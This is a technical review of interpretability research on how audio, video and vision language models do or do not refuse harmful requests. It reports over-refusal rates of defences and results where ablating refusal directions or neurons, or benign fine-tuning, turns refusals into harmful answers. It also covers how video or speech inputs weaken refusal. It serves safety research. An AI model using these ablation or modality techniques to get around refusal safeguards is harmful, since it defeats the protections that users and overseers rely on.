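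They measured over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Over-refusal rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, which they call marginal, but the increase was substantial for some models. It went from 10.8% to 21.2% in Gemma 4 E4B and from 3.2% to 10.9% in Voxtral Small.

On Qwen2-Audio, AEGIS had lower unsafe rates than six other defences. Removing the gate and applying the adapters to every input kept the unsafe rates low, but over-refusal rose by 21.9 points, rather than 5.3 with the gate. The middle layer therefore contains information that helps decide when to intervene. But because the gate learned from labelled examples, this result doesn't show that the original model uses this information as a sign of harm.

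Liao and colleagues also found that refusal probability in the late layers rises sharply with AEGIS. This adds little to the diagnosis because AEGIS keeps increasing α on risky inputs until the output meets a refusal criterion.

### What the probe may be reading

A probe or gate can succeed by detecting how a recording was made. In AEGIS, the harmless training examples were synthetic readings of ordinary instructions, while many of the harmful ones were conversations or distorted recordings. A gate that had learned only to detect unusual recordings would still catch many jailbreaks.

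The tests on unfamiliar benchmarks show that the gate doesn't depend on one benchmark's peculiarities, but it may still react to anything unlike a plain reading. XSTest can't rule this out, because its questions are plain readings. Better controls would be harmless conversations between several speakers and harmless recordings with the same distortions.

Synthetic voices can provide a similar clue. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) used one speech synthesiser for all its harmful prompts. These prompts formed a tight cluster, apart from the natural speech in the harmless recordings, in the vectors of an encoder that emphasises voice and recording conditions. A probe could therefore separate the two sets without using any of the words spoken.

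In text, the last token of an instruction can have a similar effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction at that position and found that the token's identity explained the readings in 71 of 75 runs. If harmful prompts tend to end with different words or punctuation than harmless ones, a harm direction may partly represent that difference.

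Differences between datasets also complicate the results for images. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a training-free detector on LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM and Qwen-VL-Chat. The detector applies the logit lens at each layer, then computes the cosine similarity between the resulting word scores and a vector with ones for refusal-related words and zeros elsewhere. The paper used only six unsafe and six safe prompts to locate the most useful layers, which in LLaVA were layers 16 to 29.

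The signal was weaker for jailbreak prompts than for direct requests, and it peaked later, especially when the prompt included a generated image. Jiang and colleagues suggest that combining the image with the text delays the model's safety response, which makes the attack more likely to succeed.

The detector separated unsafe from safe inputs with an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench for LLaVA, but the safe images came from MM-Vet, a general test of visual abilities. The detector might therefore have separated generated pictures and lettering from ordinary visual questions. On the text version of XSTest, where the safe and unsafe prompts come from the same collection, the AUROC was 0.868 for LLaVA and 0.762 for Qwen-VL. The test included no set of images with safe and unsafe examples made in the same way.

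HiddenDetect also cannot show whether a model recognised harm but did not refuse. Its word list includes refusal words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also words that describe harm, such as "illegal", "criminal" and "deadly". A high score could therefore mean either that the model is about to refuse or that it has recognised harm, which are the two signals the two-curve test is meant to separate.

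### Asking video models what they see

Researchers can also test recognition by asking a model about its input. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six video models and 5,020 harmful videos, using eight frames from each. The study paired each video with either an explicitly harmful question or a harmless-sounding one on the same topic, and also asked both questions without the video.

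With the video, changing the question from harmful to harmless-sounding lowered the average refusal rate from 53.1% to 14.2% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.8% to 48.3%. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

To check understanding, Zhang and colleagues asked the models about the setting, visible weapons, physical contact and the number of people. Average accuracy was between 81% and 96%, and models with higher accuracy did not consistently give fewer harmful answers. These questions test whether a model can identify a knife, for example, but not whether it recognises that the scene is dangerous. A further check on 300 videos tested this more directly, and the models' accounts of the harmful intent at least partly matched a reference in 89.9% of cases.

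This is useful evidence that the videos were intelligible, though a model may find harmful intent more readily when asked to identify it than when answering an ordinary question. A probe on the activations from the original question would test whether the model recognised the harm while answering that question.

To measure refusal, Zhang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from XSTest and MM-SafetyBench, using responses labelled as refusals or non-refusals. They averaged the projections onto this direction at four layers to get a refusal score. Each cell below gives the average refusal score, followed by the percentage of requests refused. Scores are comparable only within a model.

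| Model | Harmless text | Harmful text | Video, harmless text | Video, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.06 / 91.3 | 0.08 / 83.0 | −0.15 / 13.8 | −0.09 / 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.11 / 57.2 | 0.01 / 77.0 | −0.13 / 19.8 | −0.12 / 61.9 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 18.2 / 22.3 | 30.9 / 81.5 | 20.7 / 19.4 | 27.3 / 53.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −19.3 / 35.5 | 3.7 / 82.7 | −0.2 / 10.1 | 30.2 / 53.1 |
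| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −8.1 / 6.7 | 42.0 / 64.9 | 10.8 / 19.3 | 49.3 / 69.5 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 4.2 / 35.8 | 23.9 / 73.2 | 9.7 / 2.9 | 16.9 / 24.0 |

In every model, a harmful video with a harmless question scores lower than harmful text alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that harm in a video activates refusal more weakly than harm in text.

But the scores aren't reliably comparable between inputs with and without a video. Adding the video to the harmful question raises InternVL3.5's score from 3.7 to 30.2, yet its refusal rate falls from 82.7% to 53.1%. The study didn't test the question with a harmless video, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from adding any video at all. When the video stays the same and only the question changes, the score and the refusal rate rise together in all six models.

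The text-only refusals also need careful interpretation, because Qwen2-VL refuses 91.3% of the harmless questions when the video is missing. Many of these refusals may simply mean that it cannot answer the question without the video.

Zhang and colleagues checked that their refusal direction transfers to video. It separated refusals from other responses with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96, better than at least 95% of 200 random directions in each model. This is a useful control, but some random directions also separated the responses fairly well, with a 95th percentile between 0.75 and 0.83. Refused and answered inputs evidently differ in many ways, some of which may have little to do with refusal.

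Telling the models to summarise the visual evidence and consider it together with the question before deciding whether to answer reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 48.3% to 0.8%. Adding eight examples reduced it to 0.09%. The models can therefore use visual evidence when the prompt directs them to it. However, InternVideo2.5's refusal rate rose from 19.4% to 99.1%, and its share of safe answers fell from 44.4% to 0.9%. Without results on harmless videos, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from over-refusal.

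### When training weakens refusal

In the audio fine-tuning study, Roh and colleagues examined the gap by changing models that initially refused. They trained Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless spoken questions and answers, keeping the audio encoders fixed and training only small additions to the backbones. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%.

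They tracked the refusal direction in the other two models. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average projection at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 in one trained version and 8 in another, while the rate of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 20.2% and 32.1%. Training on transcripts of the questions used for the first version left the projection near its original level and lowered the rate to 2.1%. The wording of the training questions therefore cannot be the sole cause of these changes, at least in this model.

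Qwen2.5-Omni's results are less clear. Its projection fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and 42 after text training, but text training produced more harmful answers (16.4% compared with 9.4%). The direction is also questionable here because Roh and colleagues based it on refused and answered prompts, and the original Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one prompt and refused 519. Any peculiarity of that one prompt becomes part of the direction. Audio Flamingo 3 had refused 480 and answered 40.

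Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harm but have stopped refusing. Their main evidence is that the encoder is fixed and still passes on the same information. But training changed the backbone, which could have become worse at recognising harm from that information. Probing each layer before and after training would test this directly, but the study did not do this.

Two other results make it plausible that the models still recognised harm. Accuracy on a set of reasoning questions changed by no more than about 5 points, so the models had not broken down generally. An instruction to refuse harmful requests also lowered the rate of harmful answers to the AdvBench prompts from 65.6% to zero in one trained version of Kimi-Audio, and from 24.4% to zero in one of Audio Flamingo 3. But with this instruction the models might have refused harmless requests too, and Roh and colleagues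 do not report testing this.

They suggest that text models differ because fine-tuning them overwrites both detection and refusal. Zhao and colleagues' results count against such a sharp contrast, because the harmfulness signal in their text models survived fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful instructions.

### When refusal does not use a readable signal

Even a probe that detects only harm may rely on a signal that does not affect refusal, as at the early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni that Foo and Lee tested. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, while the second is 0 for both. A probe on the first coordinate separates the requests perfectly. If the later layers use only the second to decide whether to refuse, the model answers all of the requests, and erasing the first coordinate would not change whether it refuses.

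*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports another case in the text model OLMo-3-7B. A probe separated moral from neutral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined. To see which parts of this information refusal depended on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped progressively larger parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs.

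As the exchanged part grew, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what exchanging a single harm direction had produced. Roughly three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral information. The model could therefore represent that a request was wrong in ways that had little effect on whether it refused.

That may not hold for other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal appeared to draw on much broader moral information, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. A probe that detects cruelty in an image could therefore point to a gap between recognition and refusal in one model, but to information that refusal never used in another.

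## Finding the site where an intervention changes refusal

Researchers test whether refusal depends on a signal that a probe can read by removing the signal at one site at a time, such as the connector or a layer of the backbone, and measuring how much the model's tendency to refuse falls. Foo and Lee did this in five audio models to find out whether refusal of a harmful spoken request depends on the speech front end or on the text backbone behind it.

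### The recordings and the models

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three text benchmarks and turned them into speech with one synthetic voice. They paired each prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. This makes it harder for a direction to separate the two sets by topic alone. But the harmless prompts come from a fixed set of templates and the harmful ones are ordinary commands, so the sets still differ in form.

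Each direction was tested on categories that were not used to compute it, to check that it did not just fit the prompts it came from. The main test held out four categories (drugs, cyber attacks, biological and chemical harm, and fraud), which contain 238 pairs. A second test held out one category at a time and covered 584 pairs.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose backbone has 28 layers. The others were Audio Flamingo 3 (which uses the same kind of backbone as the main model), Voxtral-Mini-3B, and two models built on Llama-3.1, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio also gives its backbone a written transcript of the speech. A sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused too rarely for its refusals to be traced.

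At each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless recordings at the last input position. The connector's output has no comparable position, so the direction there is computed from the average of each recording's audio vectors. Each run then removes the direction at every position in one layer. Earlier, Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from all layers at once, which can show that refusal depends on the direction but not at which layers.

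### The refusal margin

The first section defined the refusal margin G with probabilities. Foo and Lee compute it from the raw scores z that the model gives to each possible first token:

G = log Σ exp(zₜ), over refusal openers − log Σ exp(zₜ), over compliance openers

The result is the same, because turning scores into probabilities divides both sums by the same number.

Suppose a model gives "I" a score of 5, "Sorry" 3, "Sure" 2 and "Here" 1. The first two tokens open refusals and the last two open compliant answers, so

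G = log(e⁵ + e³) − log(e² + e¹) = 5.127 − 2.313 = 2.81

The odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of refusing. If an ablation changes the four scores to 2, 1, 4 and 3, the margin becomes 2.313 − 4.313 = −2.00, a change of −4.81, and the model is now more likely to comply than to refuse.

The real lists contain eight refusal openers and seven compliance openers, which Foo and Lee fixed before running any intervention. They count "I" as a refusal opener because these models tend to begin refusals with "I'm sorry". In Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 stored refusals began with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I".

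### Where the margin falls

The table shows how much each ablation changed the margin for harmful speech in Qwen2.5-Omni.

| Site | Four categories held out | One category held out at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Connector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Connector, 16 directions together | −0.14 | – |
| Backbone, layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Backbone, layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Backbone, layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
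| Backbone, layer 17 | −9.19 | – |
| Backbone, layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowers the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so the model goes from leaning strongly towards refusing to leaning very slightly towards complying. The effect is largest at layer 17 and still about half as large at layer 26. At the connector, removing one direction has no measurable effect, and removing 16 directions at once has at most 2% of the effect at layer 16.

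Intervening at layer 8 has only about one seventieth of the effect of intervening at layer 16, even though the AUROC at layer 8 is at least 0.997. The templates probably contribute to that score, because a probe could score well just by recognising them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch within a single truthfulness probe for the text model Gemma-2-9B. They split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned components. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features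 on one half of the statements and tested on the other.

The other audio models resemble Qwen2.5-Omni. Their largest effects, between −4.2 and −7.7, are in the middle or late layers of the backbone. Removing the connector's direction changed the margin by −0.004 in Voxtral, −0.07 in DeSTA and +0.40 in Ultravox, where the margin shifted slightly towards refusal.

### Checking that the ablation did what it should

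Foo and Lee also removed random directions at the same sites in Qwen2.5-Omni to rule out general damage. Removing them changed the margin by no more than 0.02. Adding the layer 16 direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24, while adding a random one lowered it by 0.24.

In another control, they recorded each prompt's coordinate along the direction at the last position, ablated the direction, and then added that coordinate back at every position. They measured

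recovery = (G_restored − G_ablated) / (G_original − G_ablated)

The average recovery was 0.95, compared with 0.00 for a random coordinate. The test's design partly explains the high value, since adding the coordinate back almost rebuilds the original activation at the last position. The same number also worked at all the other positions, which is more informative because it suggests that their own coordinates matter little.

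Replacing the encoder's output with zeros for 16 recordings changed the margin by −4.7, so the model does use the audio. The small effect at the connector therefore means that the margin didn't depend on the directions removed there.

Silencing the encoder had a smaller effect than removing one direction at layer 16. If the margin for the 16 recordings started near the average of 6.85, it would still have been about 2 without any sound, possibly because a model that receives no sound may begin with "I can't hear", which counts as a refusal opener.

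They also removed a direction inside the encoder, and the margin did not change. They treat this result as uninformative because only 2% to 3% of the removed component would have remained after the encoder's final steps, so the intervention barely reached the next component.

### Self-repair

The effect at layer 8 could also be small because later layers make up for the missing signal, which is known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this in a 7-billion-parameter text model in *The Hydra Effect*. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output from another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's answer. Late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer also suppressed it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. They caution that a component may be important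 even if removing it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found that the amount varied greatly between prompts. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because removing a head tends to shorten the activation, and what remains counts for more when the model rescales it.

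Researchers can measure a "repair" after an ablation even when no component has switched on to compensate. Suppose an early component adds 5 to the refusal margin and a later one subtracts 3 in response, for a net contribution of 2. If researchers remove the early component, the later one stops subtracting 3, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 5. They would measure a repair of 3, although the later component works as it always does. A true backup, which contributes nothing until the early component is removed and then adds 3, would also leave the margin 2 lower, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases with a single ablation.

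Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, distinguished them by changing the signal gradually. They studied four text models that judged statements true or false, and set the main signal for the verdict to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. A later component's contribution then followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend instead. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so these components already worked against the signal in the intact model. The 81 components were selected because their output was related to words for true and false, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, and refusal was not tested.

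Layers also partly cancel each other's output in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of text models. In five of them, including Qwen2 and Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. A direction that is easy to read at one layer may therefore be partly gone at the next, even if no one removes it.

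### Removing several layers' directions together

If later layers restore what an ablation removes, removing the direction from several layers at once should have a much larger effect than removing it from one. Foo and Lee removed each layer's own direction from layers 8 to 15 together, and the margin changed by −6.01. That is 85% of the effect of removing the direction from layer 16 alone in the same run, and about 60 times the effect of removing it from layer 8 alone.

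This looks like self-repair, but Foo and Lee accept that the test cannot settle the matter, because the range includes layer 14, which has a sizeable effect by itself, and layer 15, which is close to the peak. Stopping at layer 13 would be fairer, because the effect of a single layer only becomes large at layer 14. If layers 8 to 13 had a large combined effect despite each doing little alone, the early signal would matter after all.

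Alternatively, the relevant information may not have reached the last position by layer 8. Foo and Lee computed the direction at that position and removed it everywhere, which would not remove a sign of harm that lies along a different direction at the audio positions. Attention could then carry that sign to the last position in later layers. This would fit the earlier finding that sound most influences Qwen2.5-Omni's choice between answers around layers 10 to 16.

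Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for images in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*. They swapped activations between matched safe and unsafe inputs in three vision models and asked each model whether the input was safe. Swaps at the changed word or image region affected the verdict in earlier layers, while swaps at the last position affected it only in later ones. The experiment measured safety judgements, not refusals, but it shows how the site where an intervention works can move through the network along with the information.

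Intervening at a layer can have a large effect on refusal even if that layer doesn't compute it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested removing the refusal direction from different late parts of four text models, and removing it from the last layer alone was enough to end refusal. The model has done nearly all of its computation by then, but the direction is still present when it picks the first word. Similarly, the results for layers 14 to 26 show where the margin depends on the direction, which may originate earlier.

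### From text to speech and back

To test whether speech and text use the same direction, Foo and Lee fed the prompts into Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text and computed a direction from those runs. Removing this text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the audio direction. In the reverse test, removing the audio direction while the model processed text had 73% of the text direction's effect. The two directions are similar but not identical (cosine similarity 0.76), and the audio direction may partly represent features of the recordings that typed prompts lack.

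This is good evidence that the model relies largely on what its backbone learned from text when it refuses spoken requests. The result is also more direct than D'Incà and colleagues' result for images, where a text direction often needed recentring before it could separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.

However, every recording was a word-for-word reading of a prompt, so the shared wording might explain the transfer. Foo and Lee therefore tested the direction on 47 recordings of reworded prompts that kept the intent but few of the original words. The direction had 75% as much effect on these as on the original recordings of the same prompts, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation. The model could still be turning speech into something like an internal transcript and treating it as text. In that case, the result would not extend to a threat that only the speaker's tone conveys.

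### Harm or the form of the prompt

The effect of −7.10 depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. When Foo and Lee replaced the templates with natural harmless questions from XSTest and recomputed the direction, the effect at layer 16 shrank to −1.79, about a quarter of its original size. This was still far larger than the effect at layer 8, where the new direction changed the margin by −0.03, but it fell below 3.55, their threshold for saying that refusal strongly depends on a layer. Much of the original effect may therefore reflect the difference between commands and templates.

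Another control makes even the smaller figure hard to interpret. It used directions computed between two sets of harmless prompts, which should have nothing to do with harm. Across eight such splits, the average absolute change in the margin was 0.47, and the largest was 1.89, slightly more than the effect with natural prompts. The comparison isn't exact because the prompts were not the same, but differences between harmless prompts can evidently move the margin by a similar amount.

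In two other synthetic voices, the safe XSTest prompts gave effects of −2.86 and −2.93, compared with −6.75 and −7.58 for the corresponding unsafe prompts. The direction may partly represent alarming wording, which the safe prompts share with the unsafe ones. Foo and Lee therefore call it "refusal-linked" and do not claim that it represents harmfulness.

### From the first word to the answer

The next table compares the effect on the margin with the effect on complete answers. The last column is the share of a model's original refusals that became harmful answers after the ablation, as judged by a classifier.

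| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 0.75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 0.24 |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 0.49 |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 0.10 |
| DeSTA | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0.00 |

The starting margin may explain part of the variation. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves Ultravox at about 5.4 and DeSTA at about 2.2, so both would still tend to open with a refusal. Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral end up below zero. This calculation is rough because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs. It doesn't explain why Voxtral, which ends up lower than Qwen2.5-Omni, produced fewer harmful answers.

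The results for Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral are weaker evidence than the others because both models refused less than 70% of harmful requests, the minimum Foo and Lee had set. For Audio Flamingo 3, they also computed and tested the direction on the same 41 refused prompts, so the direction's effect in that model is not comparable with its effect in the others.

The margin predicts the answer well only when it is far from zero. Over 180 answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin's sign matched the judges' labels 81% of the time, and 97% of the time when the margin was above 3 or below −3. For the answers after ablation, where many margins were near zero, the sign matched 70% of the time. The margin is sensitive enough to compare sites, but a claim about safety also requires the complete answers.

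All the speech was synthetic. The contrast between layer 16 and the connector held in three other voices, but nobody has repeated the experiment with human recordings, which vary much more in accent, emotion and background sound.

Qwen2.5-Omni also refused all of these harmful recordings. The experiment therefore shows what a successful refusal depends on, but a failure could still arise elsewhere. To locate a failure, researchers would need requests that the model refuses as text but answers as speech. They could copy the coordinate along the refusal direction from the text run into the speech run, one layer at a time. If the model began to refuse after a change at layer 16, the layers above it would be working, so the fault would lie earlier.

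### The same comparison in vision models

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, compared interventions in the text decoder (the backbone), connector and encoder of vision and audio models. In both types of model, interventions in the decoder clearly changed refusal, while those at the other sites had little or no effect. Random directions of the same size did little in the decoder, and checks for empty output made it unlikely that the intervention had simply broken the model. Their main image test included openly harmful text, which the model responded to more than the image. On VLGuard's unsafe prompts, the order of the sites was the same, but the effect was smaller. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the decoder's direction came from text and the others from images or sound, with different ways of averaging. They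 limit their claim to one way of computing a direction and do not conclude that refusal is absent from the encoder or connector.

### Three explanations for a null at the connector

One explanation for the null result is that the connector holds no harm signal to remove, because the backbone infers harm later from the words or objects the connector passes on. The null result, like a low probe score for harm, would then not be evidence of a fault in the connector.

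The signal could also be present but spread over many positions or directions. Averaging a recording's vectors largely discards their order, so "the guard stopped the thief" and "the thief stopped the guard" could have nearly the same average. Removing 16 directions instead of one makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because Foo and Lee computed all 16 from averages.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, show how misleading a null result from a single position can be. They gave vision models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced activations with those from a picture of the object in its usual colour. Replacing activations at only the last position switched 0% to 1% of answers to the usual colour, while replacing them at all positions in the same layer switched 60% to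 84%. In most models, the image positions alone accounted for nearly all the effect.

The same problem may affect the null result in Zhang's (2026) *Encoded but Disconnected*. Three vision models answered yes-or-no questions about objects, and in 68% to 91% of their errors, the correct answer was readable in the middle layers with the logit lens. Patching those layers corrected at most one error in 50 at any site, and Zhang concludes that the readable answer does not drive the model's output. But each patch covered only one position. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed 78% of the answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the three models, by patching every position. Zhang's replacement activations also came from questions with the opposite correct answer, so they would tend to push the model away from the answer that counted as a success. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the models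 don't use the information.

The third explanation is that the ablation removes a real signal at the connector and the backbone restores it. An audio model might lose a direction that marks a recording as harmful but keep the words, and detect the harm again from them. Researchers could check for this by measuring the coordinate along the refusal direction at each layer after the connector ablation. A drop in the early layers followed by a recovery before layer 16 would suggest restoration. If the coordinate never changed, the removed direction probably wasn't contributing to it.

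Han and colleagues made a related measurement in a vision model and found that interventions at the connector and encoder barely moved later activations along the text decoder's refusal direction. They take this as evidence that their method did not simply miss a strong signal at those sites, but say it cannot distinguish a missing signal from one the decoder restores.

Researchers could replace only the connector's output vectors for the harmful phrase or object with vectors from a harmless recording or image. Replacing the entire output would almost certainly change refusal, but it would also replace the request. The narrower replacement would test for a signal spread over several positions, whether or not it lies along one direction. If refusal fell, it would show that the connector had passed on something refusal depends on, though the backbone might represent it as harmful only later.

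## Searching for the neurons behind refusal of text and of images

Removing a direction from a model's activations does not show which parts of a layer refusal depends on, because a direction combines thousands of numbers. Researchers can narrow the search to single neurons and check whether a model uses the same ones to refuse harmful text and harmful images. In each of the ten models they had tested with VISAFE-EVAL, Li and colleagues found dozens of neurons that support refusal of text but few or none for images, and they concluded that visual safety is "diffuse". Three other studies from 2026 report sets of safety neurons that text and images share. The studies define a safety neuron differently, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

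### How the search works

Li and colleagues define a neuron as a single number that an MLP or attention step computes in one layer, read at the last input position. Each model has about a million neurons. To find the ones behind refusal of text, they used 900 harmful requests from three benchmarks and 900 harmless ones. For images, they used 2,417 harmful images and as many harmless ones, always with the neutral instruction from VISAFE-EVAL.

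They labelled each input by what the model did, and kept only harmful inputs that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. For each neuron n, they measured how far its average activation differed between the two groups:

dₙ = (āₙ(refused) − āₙ(answered)) / sₙ

Here sₙ is the neuron's standard deviation within the groups. The sign of the score came from a linear probe. They kept neurons whose score was more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and they tested the 500 most extreme.

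Li and colleagues chose these labels so that the probe would pick up refusal and not content such as weapons. But every refused input in the set is harmful and every answered one is harmless, so a neuron that only detects weapons would still score well. Separating refusal from harmful content would require harmful inputs that the model answered.

The next step removes many such neurons because it tests for an effect on refusal. The researchers replaced a candidate's activation with its average over harmless inputs and measured how much the probability of a refusal opener fell. They averaged this drop, ΔPₙ, over 250 harmful inputs and compared it with the drops from 300 control neurons:

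Zₙ = (ΔPₙ − μ_control) / σ_control

Suppose replacing a neuron lowers the probability by 0.012, while replacing a control neuron lowers it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Then Z is 5, which would rarely happen by chance.

With 500 candidates, though, about 25 irrelevant neurons would pass an ordinary 5% test. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the neurons that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which

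pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k / 500

All neurons up to that rank pass. The same procedure produces different thresholds for text and images. If 100 neurons pass, the weakest can have a p-value as high as 0.01, or a Z of about 2.3, but if only one passes, its p-value must be 0.0001 or lower, or a Z of at least about 3.7. A neuron with a moderate effect therefore passes more easily in the text search, where many others have strong effects, and this probably exaggerates the difference between the two counts.

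They then fixed all the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the search twice, to find backup neurons that self-repair might have hidden. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons. Some of the later ones may not be backups, because removing the first group from the list also lets lower-ranked candidates into the 500. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round still found 30 neurons, so the search was incomplete.

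### What the neurons do

The table shows how many neurons the search found and how refusal changed after Li and colleagues ablated them. The harmful-text columns are averages over the eight image conditions of VISAFE-EVAL. The harmful-image columns use the neutral instruction. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful text refused | Without text neurons | Without visual neurons | Harmful images refused | Without text neurons | Without visual neurons |
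|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8 | −72.0 | +6.4 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93.0 | −87.0 | −0.8 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97.0 | −27.0 | +0.6 | 88.7 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98.3 | −8.0 | −0.6 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 97.9 | −40.0 | −1.4 | 50.8 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
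| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88.3 | −43.1 | +0.6 | 57.8 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3 | −48.9 | −0.8 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 98.4 | −26.7 | – | 89.1 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 51 | 0 | 72.5 | −65.0 | – | 10.4 | +0.2 | – |

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful text by 43 points on average, though the drop ranged from 8 to 87. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the drop, since accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

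In some models, the ablation mostly changes how a refusal is worded. On 200 unfamiliar requests, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's refusals by 30.5 points when Li and colleagues counted phrases such as "I'm sorry", but by only 7.5 points when GPT-4o judged whether the model had declined. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the drops were 22.5 and 21.0 points, so the ablation changed the decision itself. The search can produce either result because it scores a neuron by its effect on the first word.

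Without the text neurons, refusal of harmful images also falls, by 20 points on average, and in Qwen3.5-9B it falls four times as far as refusal of harmful text. The search with images should have found such neurons, but it confirmed at most nine in any model. Each text neuron's effect on images may have been too small for the search to confirm it individually, or the neuron may have ranked outside the top 500. Either way, the image search evidently misses neurons that together have a substantial effect.

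The visual neurons found in the search have large effects on new images from the same collection. Ablating the only one found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal on those images by 40 points. But on VISAFE-EVAL's images, ablating visual neurons raised refusal in six of the eight models that have them. Li and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to surface features of the images used in the search. The BeaverTails-V dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images used.

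No neuron passed in either of the last two models. GLM-4.1V-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful images in the search, so there was little refusal to explain. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90%, so a lack of refusals doesn't explain its result.

### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also compared text and images using directions, and concluded that about five capture text safety while visual safety takes at least 50. They found the directions with generalised eigenvalue decomposition, a method that ranks directions by how well they separate harmful from harmless activations. They then removed the top k at one layer:

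h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, k

The next table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, with refusals identified by keywords. The last column subtracts the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random | Images, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
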